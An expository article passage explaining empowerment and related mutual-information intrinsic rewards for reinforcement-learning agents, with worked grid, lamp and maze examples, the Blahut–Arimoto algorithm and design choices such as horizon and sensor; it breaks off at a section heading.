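# Mutual information between actions and environment states as an intrinsic reward: what maximising it produces and where it fails

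## What it means to reward an agent for influence

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent can influence its future situation. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005. Artificial intelligence researchers use it and several related measures to train agents without setting them a task. The agent earns reward for having or exercising influence over its surroundings, and its behaviour follows from that reward and from how its surroundings work.

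In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a single utility function that would serve any agent, partly because the designer of an adaptive system usually has to write one by hand to tell the system which situations to prefer, then write another when the task or the machine changes. They drew on examples from nature and games. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money lets a person do more things, and a player of the board game Othello should, other things being equal, prefer the position with more available moves. Someone who does not yet know what to do can still sensibly choose situations that offer more options.

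### States, actions and rewards

In the usual mathematical setting, the world is in some state s at each time step, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s' with probability p(s'|s,a). These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning, the standard way of training such agents, gives the agent a numerical reward after each step and adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards are normally weighted less, using a discount factor γ slightly below one.

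In most applications, a person decides what earns reward, such as points in a game or metres walked by a robot. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent can compute from its own experience, without a task set by a designer. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore begins with states, actions and dynamics but no reward function. The reward has to come from these three, and influence is one candidate.

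### Measuring influence in bits

To turn influence into a number, one first needs a measure of uncertainty. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where X is an uncertain quantity and the sum runs over its possible values x. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certainty has none. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a bet on heads is usually right. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one has seen some other quantity Y. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

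I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

or the average number of bits that Y gives away about X. It is zero when the two have nothing to do with each other, and it comes out the same if X and Y change places.

Action-state information is the mutual information between the agent's action A and the next state S', with the current state s held fixed. Because of the symmetry there are two ways to write it:

I(A;S'|s) = H(S'|s) − H(S'|A,s)

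I(A;S'|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S',s)

In the first version, the term H(S'|s) is large when many different things may happen next. The second term subtracts the part of that variety that remains unpredictable even when the action is known. The remainder is the variety that the agent itself brings about. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes the two ingredients as variety and controllability.

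The second version works backwards from the resulting state to the action. H(A|s) is large when the agent varies its actions, and H(A|S',s) is small when the action can be inferred from the starting state and the resulting one. The reward therefore favours taking many different actions whose results can be told apart.

Suppose an agent on a square grid moves north, south, east or west with equal probability. From an open cell, it is equally likely to reach any of the four neighbouring cells, so H(S'|s) is 2 bits. The move determines the destination, so H(S'|A,s) is 0, and the mutual information between the action and the next state is 2 bits.

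In a corner, two of the four moves run into walls and leave the agent where it was, so there are only three outcomes. An agent that chooses evenly among the four moves stays put half the time and reaches each of the two neighbouring cells a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits. Bumping into the walls less often raises this slightly, up to a maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, when all three outcomes are equally likely. The backward version of the formula accounts for the lost information, since an agent that stayed put may have tried either wall and the result does not show which.

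Randomness in the outcome of a move lowers the agent's influence too. Suppose the floor of the open cell is slippery, and one move in five goes in a random direction out of the four. All four destinations are still equally likely, so the variety is still 2 bits, but knowing the move now leaves 0.85 bits of uncertainty about the destination. The agent's influence falls to 1.15 bits. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states. By that measure, the slippery floor reduces the effective number of destinations from four to about 2.2.

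The extreme case is a screen of random noise that shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns at each step, whatever the agent does. H(S'|s) is then 10 bits, five times as much as in the open cell, but H(S'|A,s) is also 10 bits, so the mutual information is 0. A switch with ten settings, any of which the agent can select in one step, gives log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which is more than the open cell gives. The switch gives the same amount even if it is connected to nothing, so this reward can trap an agent into operating a useless switch.

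Many outcomes depend partly on the agent's choice and partly on noise. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine whose display responds to a button press with a digit and a colour. The agent's choice of button determines the digit and a coin flip determines the colour, so the agent controls 1 of the 2 bits of variety on the display. The machine also has an alarm that rings at a fixed but unknown time, or never, regardless of which buttons the agent presses. The agent has no influence over the alarm, even though it might be useful to know when it will ring.

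*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) groups three other intrinsic rewards under curiosity and entropy. Novelty is high when the agent reaches a rarely visited state, prediction error when an outcome differs from the agent's forecast, and information gain when an outcome improves its model of the world. Action-state information does not depend on how much the agent has left to discover. The ten-way switch still yields 3.32 bits on the thousandth visit, when the other three rewards have faded.

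### From mutual information to empowerment

An agent in the open cell that always walks north has an action-state information of 0, because H(A|s) is 0 when its actions never vary. Yet it could still reach the same four cells. Mutual information therefore depends on the agent's habits as well as its opportunities, and a measure of opportunity needs to separate the two.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv found the tool in the theory of communication. A sender puts a signal X into a noisy line, which engineers call a channel, and a receiver gets a signal Y at the other end. The probabilities p(y|x) describe the channel completely. How much information gets through depends partly on how the sender uses the line, and the channel capacity is the amount under the best possible use:

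C = max I(X;Y), over all choices of p(x).

They then treated the agent as the sender and its own later perception as the receiver, with the environment as the noisy line between them. The agent performs a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and reads its sensor once they are over. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n}), over all choices of p(aⁿ).

An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable results has 1 bit. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach. In the original grid, the agent could move in four directions or stand still, so an open cell gave log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, for a single step.

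Klyubin and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring capacity to plain mutual information. The first, which the agent walking north illustrates, is that mutual information depends on both p(x) and p(y|x), whereas capacity depends only on the channel, p(y|x). *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) later likened measuring capacity to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, which is its body in its environment.

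Their second reason is that mutual information is symmetric, so it does not distinguish influence from correlation. People who carry umbrellas get rained on more often than people who do not, so a record of umbrellas and showers would show mutual information between them, even though umbrellas do not cause rain. The correlation arises because people carry umbrellas when the sky looks like rain. Capacity assumes complete control over the input. If people picked up umbrellas at random, the correlation would vanish, and the capacity of the channel from umbrellas to rain would correctly be zero. Holding the current state fixed also removes the correlation, provided that the state includes everything the agent reacts to.

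In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv considered the simpler measure of counting available actions but found it inadequate, because different actions may lead to the same result and the same action may lead to different results. Capacity accounts for both possibilities, but it does not determine what counts as a different result. For example, turning a page with the left hand or the right produces the same outcome if we observe only the page, but different outcomes if we also observe the hands.

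The formula above does not mention where the agent starts, and this can matter a great deal. Picture a lamp with a single button that flips it from on to off or from off to on. Someone who does not know whether the lamp was on to begin with, and thinks both equally likely, learns nothing about its final condition from the news that the agent pressed the button. Without the starting state, then, the capacity is 0. With it, the capacity is 1 bit, because the agent can have the lamp on or off as it pleases. The paper of 2008 set out this state-by-state version in general form, and it is the version an agent needs if it is to compare one place with another:

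E(s) = max I(A;S'|s), over all choices of p(a).

### Having options and using them

An agent can seek influence by trying to have control over what happens next or by exercising that control. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there has control over where to go next, because many trails start there. A hiker who sets off down one of those trails, choosing different ones on different days, is exercising that control.

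Potential empowerment corresponds to the peak. It is the channel capacity from the agent's behaviour to later states, starting in a given state, and it belongs to the state: it is how much influence the agent could have from there. Effective empowerment corresponds to the trails. It is the mutual information that a particular policy, or a particular set of policies, actually achieves from that state:

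E_eff(π,s) = I(A;S'|s) when the agent follows π

E_pot(s) = the largest value of E_eff(π,s) over all π

Here A stands for whatever behaviour we choose to count, from a single move to a whole way of acting. Effective empowerment cannot exceed potential empowerment, and the two are equal only when the agent uses its options as fully as the situation allows. Ji and colleagues credit the distinction to Capdepuy (2010), who called effective empowerment "actualized empowerment" in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*.

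E_pot(s) and effective empowerment reward different behaviour. An agent that receives E_pot(s) at every step has a reason to travel to states with many options and stay among them, but no reason to do anything in particular there. It could leave the ten-way switch at the same setting for ever and collect 3.32 bits a step while its effective empowerment is 0. Salge and his co-authors likewise point out that the distribution of actions that achieves the capacity is not the one an empowerment-seeking agent follows. The agent computes that distribution only to value its position. Effective empowerment gives the opposite incentive. An agent that always starts in the corner of the grid, and is scored on its effective empowerment there, can earn up to 1.58 bits by varying its first move, but the existence of better places elsewhere adds nothing to its score.

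Authors have not always distinguished the two, so readers can't tell from the word "empowerment" alone which one a paper means. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), for example, describes empowerment as an intrinsic reward in terms of maximising I(S';A|S) over the policy. The capital S means that this quantity is averaged over the states the policy visits. An agent can raise it by choosing actions with more distinguishable outcomes in the state it is in, or by spending more time in states where its actions make a difference, so the formula combines both incentives.

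### Why influence might be worth rewarding

Salge, Glackin and Polani use the example of a corkscrew to explain why one might want an agent that seeks influence for its own sake. Most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in sight, and they don't reach that answer by imagining their whole lives with and without it. On this account, they value preparedness, which empowerment is an attempt to quantify. Jung and colleagues point out that a goalkeeper about to face a penalty from an unfamiliar player stands in the middle of the goal for much the same reason, since that is the best place to be when one does not yet know where one will have to go.

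Salge and colleagues turned this idea into the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that empowerment provides a motivation that doesn't depend on any particular task, and that the resulting behaviour is beneficial for a range of goals. They note that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out the state someone wants it to reach if that state is not highly empowered. On the grid, for example, an agent that follows potential empowerment drifts away from the corners, so it would be unsuited to fetching something from one. They did not consider the evidence conclusive at the time. In 2026, Ji and colleagues proved a limited version of the hypothesis, for worlds with a finite number of states.

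## Choosing which actions, which states and how far ahead

To calculate empowerment, one must first choose what A and S' in the formula stand for. A could be a single action or a whole policy, and S' could be the agent's next position or the state of the entire world a hundred steps later. Researchers have chosen differently, and the same place can look attractive under one definition and dangerous under another.

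### Single actions, fixed sequences and skills

The simplest input is a single action. But on the square grid, every cell that doesn't touch a wall then scores 2 bits, so an agent in the middle of a large room has no reason to prefer one direction. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) uses sequences of n actions instead, because differences between situations may only show after several steps.

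The agent chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without consulting its sensor until the end, which engineers call open-loop control. Each sequence can then be treated as a single action, so the mathematics of channel capacity applies unchanged. However, the number of sequences grows quickly with their length, and an agent with four possible moves has more than a million sequences of ten steps.

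An agent that commits to a fixed sequence of actions also can't respond to what happens along the way. In the earlier example, a single button flips a lamp on or off. Suppose the agent now has two steps, and a power surge between them leaves the lamp on or off with equal probability. If the agent decides in advance whether to press the button after the surge, the lamp ends up on half the time either way, so the agent has no influence over it and the capacity is 0. An agent that looks at the lamp after the surge before deciding can choose whether it ends up on or off, so its influence is 1 bit.

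This second kind of control, in which actions react to each new state, is closed-loop. To measure it, researchers replace the action sequence with a skill, which is a policy π(a|s,z) selected by a code z. The code is now the input to the channel, and effective empowerment becomes I(Z;S'|s₀), where s₀ is the state in which the skill starts. The lamp needs only two codes, one for finishing with the lamp on and one for finishing with it off. Ji and colleagues show that drawing the codes with equal probability doesn't lower the maximum, since a behaviour that should be more probable can be assigned to more codes.

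Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, built a grid world to show how badly empowerment computed over fixed action sequences can mislead an agent. A narrow corridor leads to an open square patterned like a chessboard. On half the cells only left and right are safe, on the other half only up and down, and a wrong move sends the agent to a corner where it stays stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't observe its state as it moves soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. For sequences of one to six moves, the exact empowerment was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent maximising it would stay in the corridor. Agents with closed-loop skills, which choose each action after observing the current state, learned to travel all over the square.

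Gregor and colleagues also trained both kinds of agent on ordinary grids with random pushes, and converted the results into a rough number of states that each could reach. In a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, the closed-loop agent could reach 45.9 states and the open-loop agent 4.7. In a single 10-by-10 room, doubling the time from 10 to 20 steps raised the closed-loop figure from 12.6 to 15.1 but the open-loop figure only from 3.7 to 4.1. These are estimates from trained networks, so part of the gap might come from one agent learning better than the other, but the exact calculation for the chessboard also shows an advantage for the closed-loop agent.

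A disadvantage of skills is that they have to be trained. The capacity of fixed action sequences depends only on the dynamics, whereas a value based on skills also depends on what the agent has learned so far. Gregor and colleagues defend this dependence, arguing that a possible outcome is no use to an agent that cannot learn to achieve it. They add that an agent should aim for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, which is harder to estimate than its current control.

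### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, wanted an exact value for reactive influence, rather than one that depends on a trained set of skills. They let each action depend on everything the agent has seen and done since s₀, and define process empowerment as

E_PR(s₀) = max I(S_{T+1}; S₁,…,S_T, A₀,…,A_T | s₀),

where the maximum runs over all such ways of reacting. The quantity is the information that the whole path, states as well as actions, gives about the final state. When chance plays no part, the actions already determine the states along the way, and process empowerment equals the open-loop value.

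Their main example is a grid called the Windy Bridge. A narrow strip of land on the left leads over a short bridge to a large open area on the right. Wind can push the agent off the bridge into the water, where it can no longer affect anything. With fixed action sequences, empowerment dips towards the middle of the bridge because so many of them end in the water. An agent that moves towards higher empowerment therefore stays on the left. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge, so an agent that followed it would cross.

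In two other tests, Tiomkin and colleagues mixed moves that increase empowerment with the moves of a ready-made controller. In the Hallway, the controller pushes the agent to the right, where a horseshoe-shaped obstacle traps it a third of the time. Without noise, both open-loop and process empowerment got the agent round the obstacle. When one step in five was random, only process empowerment did, although both used a three-step horizon. In the Race, the controller drives the agent round a circular track but steers it off the track at certain points. With a quarter of the steps random, open-loop empowerment prevented almost no crashes, while process empowerment still worked.

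Process empowerment is not a pure measure of influence, however, because it counts intermediate states as part of the input, and those states depend partly on chance. If we remove the lamp's button, the surge still sets the lamp at random, and the lamp's state just after the surge still reveals its final state. Process empowerment is then 1 bit even though the agent cannot affect the lamp. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the effects of noise. They describe a purer version that would leave out the intermediate observations while still letting the agent react to them, but they do not yet have a comparable algorithm for it. Some of the difference on the Windy Bridge may therefore be due to the wind. The Hallway and the Race are better evidence for the measure, because there the agent had to get somewhere.

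### One later state or the whole path

Klyubin and colleagues read the sensor once, at the end of the sequence. Capdepuy counted every observation along the way, and *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) sets the two definitions side by side. Capdepuy's version uses directed information, a quantity from the theory of communication with feedback:

I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁).

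Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations gave already.

On the grid, an agent making two moves from an open cell can follow 16 different paths (4 bits) but end in only nine different cells (3.17 bits). After ten moves in a large enough room, the path carries up to 20 bits and the final cell up to 6.92. An agent rewarded for the whole path can therefore earn as much by wandering around one spot as by going anywhere, provided that it varies its route. But using the whole path recovers the bit that fixed sequences lost with the lamp, because the lamp's states after the surge and at the end together show whether the agent pressed the button in between.

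One can also vary the number of actions, the number of observations and the gap between them. Kiefer cites earlier work in which such variations turn empowerment into several existing measures of control in dynamical systems.

Ji and colleagues read a single state, but at a random time. After each step, the skill stops with probability 1−γ, and S₊ is the state at that moment:

p(s₊ = s | s₀,z) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ p(s_t = s | s₀,z).

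This distribution is the skill's state occupancy. The discount factor γ sets the timescale. With γ at 0.99, the skill runs for about a hundred steps on average. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) uses the same definition and notes that other researchers prefer a fixed number of steps.

A random stopping time avoids a problem with fixed horizons, which can count nearby states as out of reach. An agent that has to move at every step can't be in a neighbouring cell after exactly two moves, so a two-step horizon excludes the cells next to it. A three-step horizon includes them but excludes the starting cell. State occupancy also favours skills that reach a distinctive place and stay there, because a skill that passes through quickly is harder to recognise. The drawback is that all skills begin in the same state, so the early states reveal little about which skill is running.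 With γ at 0.9, one draw in ten is the starting state. Ji and colleagues avoid this in *Scaling Empowered Agents* by starting the sum one step later.

### How far ahead to look

A short horizon can miss influence that depends on several actions together. Suppose an agent can see a lamp but not the two switches that control it. The agent sets one switch at the first step and the other at the second, choosing up or down at random each time. After the second step, the lamp lights up if exactly one switch is up, a rule called exclusive or (XOR).

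Someone who knows that the first switch is up still has no idea whether the lamp will be on, because that depends on the second. The second switch alone is equally uninformative. Both together determine the outcome:

I(A₁;S₂) = 0, I(A₂;S₂) = 0, I(A₁,A₂;S₂) = 1 bit.

If we reward the agent at each step for the mutual information between its latest action and the next reading of the lamp, it gets nothing at the first step, because the lamp stays dark whatever the agent does, and nothing at the second. Its total reward is 0, although it has complete control over the lamp.

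This depends on the agent not seeing the switches. If the current state includes the position of the first switch, the second action carries 1 bit, because one can then tell from the lamp how the agent set the second switch. The first action still gets no credit for its part in controlling the lamp.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the intrinsic reward as a discounted sum of one-step terms, each of which averages to the action-state information. A discount factor close to one makes the agent plan far ahead to collect these rewards, but each reward still measures influence over the next state only.

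A very long horizon can leave the agent with no preference between states. Suppose the agent can move or stand still on a five-by-five grid. With a horizon of one step, the centre scores 2.32 bits and a corner 1.58. At four steps, the centre can reach all 25 cells, for 4.64 bits, while the corner can reach 15, for 3.91. At eight steps, every cell can be reached from every other, so they all score 4.64. If there is noise and the agent cannot react to it, a longer horizon can also lower the scores, as it did on the chessboard.

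Long horizons also require a lot of computation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation gives the value of a state recursively from the values of its neighbours. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that empowerment has no such recursive form, so every state needs a separate optimisation. This may be because the value of an action can depend on later actions, as with the XOR lamp, where the first action can't be valued without considering the second.

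### Why the current state has to stay fixed

Action-state information holds the current state fixed. It might seem simpler to treat the state as another input and reward the agent for how much the state and the action together tell us about what comes next. The chain rule of information theory splits that quantity in two:

I((S,A);S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S'|S).

The first term on the right is how much we could predict about the next state from the current one without knowing the action. The second is the agent's influence, averaged over the states it visits. Suppose the room contains a dial that starts each episode at one of 1,024 settings, all equally likely, and never moves. Then I(S;S') is 10 bits and I(A;S'|S) is 0. The agent would earn 10 bits a step from the dial whatever it did, about three times what it could earn by operating the ten-way switch.

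I(A;S') isn't conditioned on the current state, so it also counts correlations that the action didn't cause, like the one between umbrellas and rain. Belikov gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its action never varies within a room, so the action-state information, which is conditioned on the current state, is 0. But if the agent is equally likely to be in either room and stays there, both its action and its next state reveal which room it is in, so I(A;S') is at least 1 bit.

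Holding the current state fixed limits what the reward can achieve. The overall variety of states is H(S') = H(S'|S) + I(S;S'), but only H(S'|S), the variety available from one state to the next, contributes to the reward. Belikov points out that the agent can therefore earn the reward while staying in a small area with plenty of states to switch between.

Implementations don't always follow the formula either. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained a model to recognise skills from the states they lead to. When they conditioned it on each skill's starting state, it overfitted to those starting states. On continuous control tasks, they got better results by training it on pairs of states from anywhere along a skill's path, although they still used the true starting state to calculate the reward.

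### What the agent perceives

Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensor. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) distinguishes observation empowerment from state empowerment. In a deterministic environment, observation empowerment depends on how many different final observations the agent can bring about, and state empowerment depends on how many different final states it can bring about. Suppose an agent can put a box in any of 16 places, but its sensor shows only whether the box is on the left or the right. Its state empowerment is 4 bits and its observation empowerment is 1 bit.

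Csaky proves that observation empowerment cannot exceed state empowerment when the sensor's settings are fixed, but this limit no longer holds if the agent can change them. An agent that can point its camera at any of ten posters has 3.32 bits of observation empowerment without moving anything in the room, and an agent that can write directly to its own sensor has as many bits as the sensor can hold. Csaky therefore suggests counting only the control that passes through a change in the world. Interface empowerment separately measures the agent's influence over the external conditions that sensing depends on, such as a clear line of sight.

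State empowerment rules out the tricks with the sensor, but calculating it requires access to the true state, which an agent outside a simulation rarely has. Observation empowerment needs only the agent's own experience, so it depends on what the agent is uncertain about. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define empowerment over the observations an agent anticipates, and study it in a T-shaped maze where the agent can go left, go right or look at a cue. Suppose one arm holds cheese, the other gives a shock, and the cue shows which is which. An agent that doesn't know where the cheese is expects the same mixture of cheese and shock from both arms, so it has only two distinguishable options, looking at the cue or entering an arm, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Once it knows, all three actions have different expected results, and its empowerment rises to 1.58 bits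 even though it has gained no new actions.

The designer also has to choose which part of the state to measure influence over. Random variation, such as the screen of noise, needs no special treatment because the agent can't control it. In an experiment by Gregor and colleagues, an agent could change the values of two handwritten digits, but the handwriting was chosen at random. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of values, and the agent learned to control about 99.5 states. The designer does need to account for trivial things the agent can control, such as the disconnected switch.

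The usual remedy is to leave such things out of the measurement. In the survival game Crafter, Ji and colleagues measure only the agent's influence over its inventory, because an agent rewarded for influence over its own health would have a reason to learn skills that reduce its health. The policy can still use everything it observes. However, the reward now depends on the designer's opinion of what is worth controlling, although it was meant to work without a designer's goals.

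### Influence in the other direction

Closed-loop skills work because the environment also influences the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) calls this influence plasticity and defines it as the directed information from observations to actions. An agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions has no plasticity. The paper treats agent and environment as two systems that exchange signals, so the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment is the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence on Bob equals Bob's openness to influence from Alice. More chips give Alice more possible bets, which raises both.

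Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximise both over the same stretch of time. The sum of the two has an upper limit, which depends on the length of the stretch and on how many actions and observations are possible. Csaky derives a similar limit. If everything passes through an interface that can carry b bits, the influence going out and the influence coming in add up to at most b. Abel and colleagues note that an agent can still alternate between the two.

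The lamp with the power surge illustrates the trade-off. An agent that wants the lamp on presses the button whenever the surge has turned it off. What it sees determines what it does, so its plasticity is 1 bit. Its empowerment, measured as directed information under this one policy, is 0, because the lamp always ends up on and knowing the action doesn't help predict its state. An agent that presses at random has a plasticity of 0 and an empowerment of 1 bit. Most people would say the first agent controls the lamp, but a measure of influence reflects this only if it also counts the other skills the agent could have used.

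### The options and their consequences

| Choice | Option | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Sequence fixed in advance | Follows from the dynamics alone; understates influence when chance intervenes |
| | Skill code | Includes reactions; depends on what the agent has learned |
| | Process empowerment | Exact and includes reactions; also counts noise along the way |
| Later state | Final state | Different routes to the same place count once |
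| | Whole path | Different routes count separately |
| | State at a random stopping time | Favours skills that reach a distinctive place and stay |
| Horizon | Short | Misses the joint effect of several actions |
| | Long | Costly; can give every place the same score |
| Current state | Held fixed | Isolates the agent's influence |
| | Treated as an input | Adds whatever is predictable without the agent |
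| Counted variables | Everything the agent observes | Needs no outside knowledge; open to tricks with the sensor |
| | A selected part | Leaves out trivial control; the designer decides what matters |

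## Exact calculation in small discrete worlds, and the behaviour it produces

A computer can calculate empowerment exactly if the world is small, its dynamics are known, and the designer has chosen the actions, states and horizon. Researchers first did this for grids and mazes to see which places scored highest, and later used the scores to guide an agent.

### Counting the reachable states

The calculation is easiest when chance plays no part. Each action sequence then has a single outcome, so H(S'|A,s) is 0 and the mutual information is just H(S'|s), the variety of outcomes. Variety is greatest when all the reachable states are equally likely. The agent can always arrange this by picking one sequence for each reachable state and choosing evenly among those sequences. If N states are within reach,

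E(s) = log₂ N.

Salge and colleagues give this derivation, and Ji and colleagues repeat it for fixed action sequences in their paper of 2026.

On the open grid, for example, the nine cells an agent can be in after two moves give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Four of the 16 possible sequences, such as north then south, lead back to the start, eight lead to the four diagonal neighbours, and four go straight to a cell two steps away. An agent that chose all 16 sequences with equal probability would therefore get only 3 bits.

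After n steps in a large enough room, the agent can be in any of (n+1)² cells, so its empowerment is 2 log₂(n+1), which grows slowly with n. A program can calculate this without trying every sequence, by listing the cells the agent could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. At ten steps the list has 121 entries, although more than a million sequences lead to them.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

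Counting doesn't work when outcomes are uncertain, because a state the agent reaches only by luck is not something it can choose. One has to search for the mixture of actions that gives the most information. The usual method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972 for communication channels. It needs a table of p(s'|a), the probability of each resulting state for each action, and proceeds as follows:

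1. Give every action the same probability p(a).
2. Work out how often each state occurs overall: p(s') = Σ p(a) p(s'|a), summing over actions.
3. Score each action by how far its outcomes differ from that overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(s'|a) log₂ [p(s'|a) / p(s')], summing over states.
4. Average the scores, Σ p(a) d(a). This is the mutual information for the current mixture.
5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
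6. Repeat from step 2 until the mutual information barely changes.

Take a lamp with three buttons. One always turns it on, one always turns it off, and the "random" button leaves it on or off with equal probability. If the agent presses all three equally often, the lamp is on half the time. The "on" button makes a half-likely outcome certain, so it scores log₂(1/0.5), or 1, and so does the "off" button. The "random" button leaves the odds as they were and scores 0. The average is 0.67 bits. Each update then doubles the weight of "on" and "off" relative to "random":

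| Updates | p(on) | p(off) | p(random) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 bits |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.80 bits |
| 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 8/17 | 8/17 | 1/17 | 0.94 bits |

The shortfall roughly halves with each update, so the value approaches 1 bit as the weight of the "random" button falls towards 0, though the weight never reaches 0. An agent gains nothing from that button, since it can already bring about both outcomes reliably. Every action has to start with some weight, because the update only multiplies weights and so can't raise one from 0. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), which applies the algorithm to text games, stops updating when the value changes by less than a millionth of a bit. The lamp would take 19 updates to reach that point.

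In a deterministic world, a single Blahut–Arimoto update from evenly chosen actions reaches the maximum. In the corner of the grid, where choosing evenly gives 1.5 bits, the two blocked moves score 1 each and the two free moves score 2 each. The update changes the probability of each blocked move to 1/6 and each free move to 1/3. All three outcomes are then equally likely, which gives the maximum of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) accordingly counts reachable states in a grid world without noise and uses Blahut–Arimoto in a noisy one.

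### Why long horizons are expensive

With k actions and a horizon of n steps, the table needs a row for each of the kⁿ action sequences. On the slippery grid, each of the roughly one million ten-move sequences has 121 possible end cells, so one update goes through about 127 million entries. An eleventh step would quadruple the number of rows. In an open room, many rows would be identical and a program could merge them, but near walls the order of the moves matters. The whole calculation must be repeated for every starting cell.

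Salge and colleagues describe a method for looking further ahead, called impoverished empowerment, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv. It keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most, then starts again from where they end. Without noise, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells are worth as much as two that end far apart. A little noise helps because it makes the neighbouring outcomes overlap, so the method favours sequences that spread out.

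The result also depends on the accuracy of the table. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* fills in the table from sampled games, so an action tried only once appears to have the same effect every time. If an agent tries ten buttons once each in front of the screen of random noise, it will probably see ten different patterns, and the algorithm will calculate 3.32 bits of influence where there is none. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, produced another kind of false reading in a tiny ring-shaped world that changed on a schedule outside the agent's control. Treating that schedule as one of the agent's actions gave an empowerment of 1 bit instead of 0.

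### Maps of a box and a maze

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless grid where it could move in four directions or stand still. After five steps it could be in any of 61 cells, so every cell scored log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. They then put a box in one cell and recalculated the scores. The versions differed in whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor showed where the box was.

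| | Fixed box | Box the agent can push |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor shows only the agent's position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Sensor also shows the box's position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

A fixed box slightly reduces the agent's options. From the worst starting cell, the agent loses about three of its 61 destinations. A box that moves adds options, because two routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. From the best starting cell, the agent can produce about 221 combinations of its position and the box's. When the sensor can't detect the box, the agent can still push it, but the map has the same value for every starting cell.

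The same paper mapped a maze of ten by ten cells. With a horizon of one step, the values ranged from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can only stay or step back out, to 2.32 bits in cells with no adjacent wall. At five steps they ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and about 46 reachable cells. At ten steps, the cells with high values were roughly those with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. This is a little surprising, because the calculation covers only ten steps while the average distance depends on the whole maze.

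Salge and colleagues report that Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv later found a similar relationship in a box-pushing world and in random networks. In the box world, the relationship failed to hold when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. A maze is much the same everywhere, so the nearby part is fairly representative of the rest, but nobody had established when this holds in general. Ji and colleagues have since proved a link between empowerment and central states.

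The scores also depend on the horizon. At one step, the middle of a sealed three-by-three room scores as highly as an open field, but at two steps the agent can reach 9 cells in the room and 13 in the field. At a hundred steps every cell in the maze scores the same, as every cell in the five-by-five grid does at eight. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no situation is better for them than any other.

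Klyubin and colleagues calculated a value for each cell and coloured a map accordingly, but no agent moved in any of these studies. Statements such as "the agent is drawn to the box" are therefore predictions, and they depend on how the agent uses the map. An agent that always steps to the best neighbouring cell would approach a visible, movable box from nearby, but more than five cells away it would have no reason to prefer any direction.

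### Agents that act on the values

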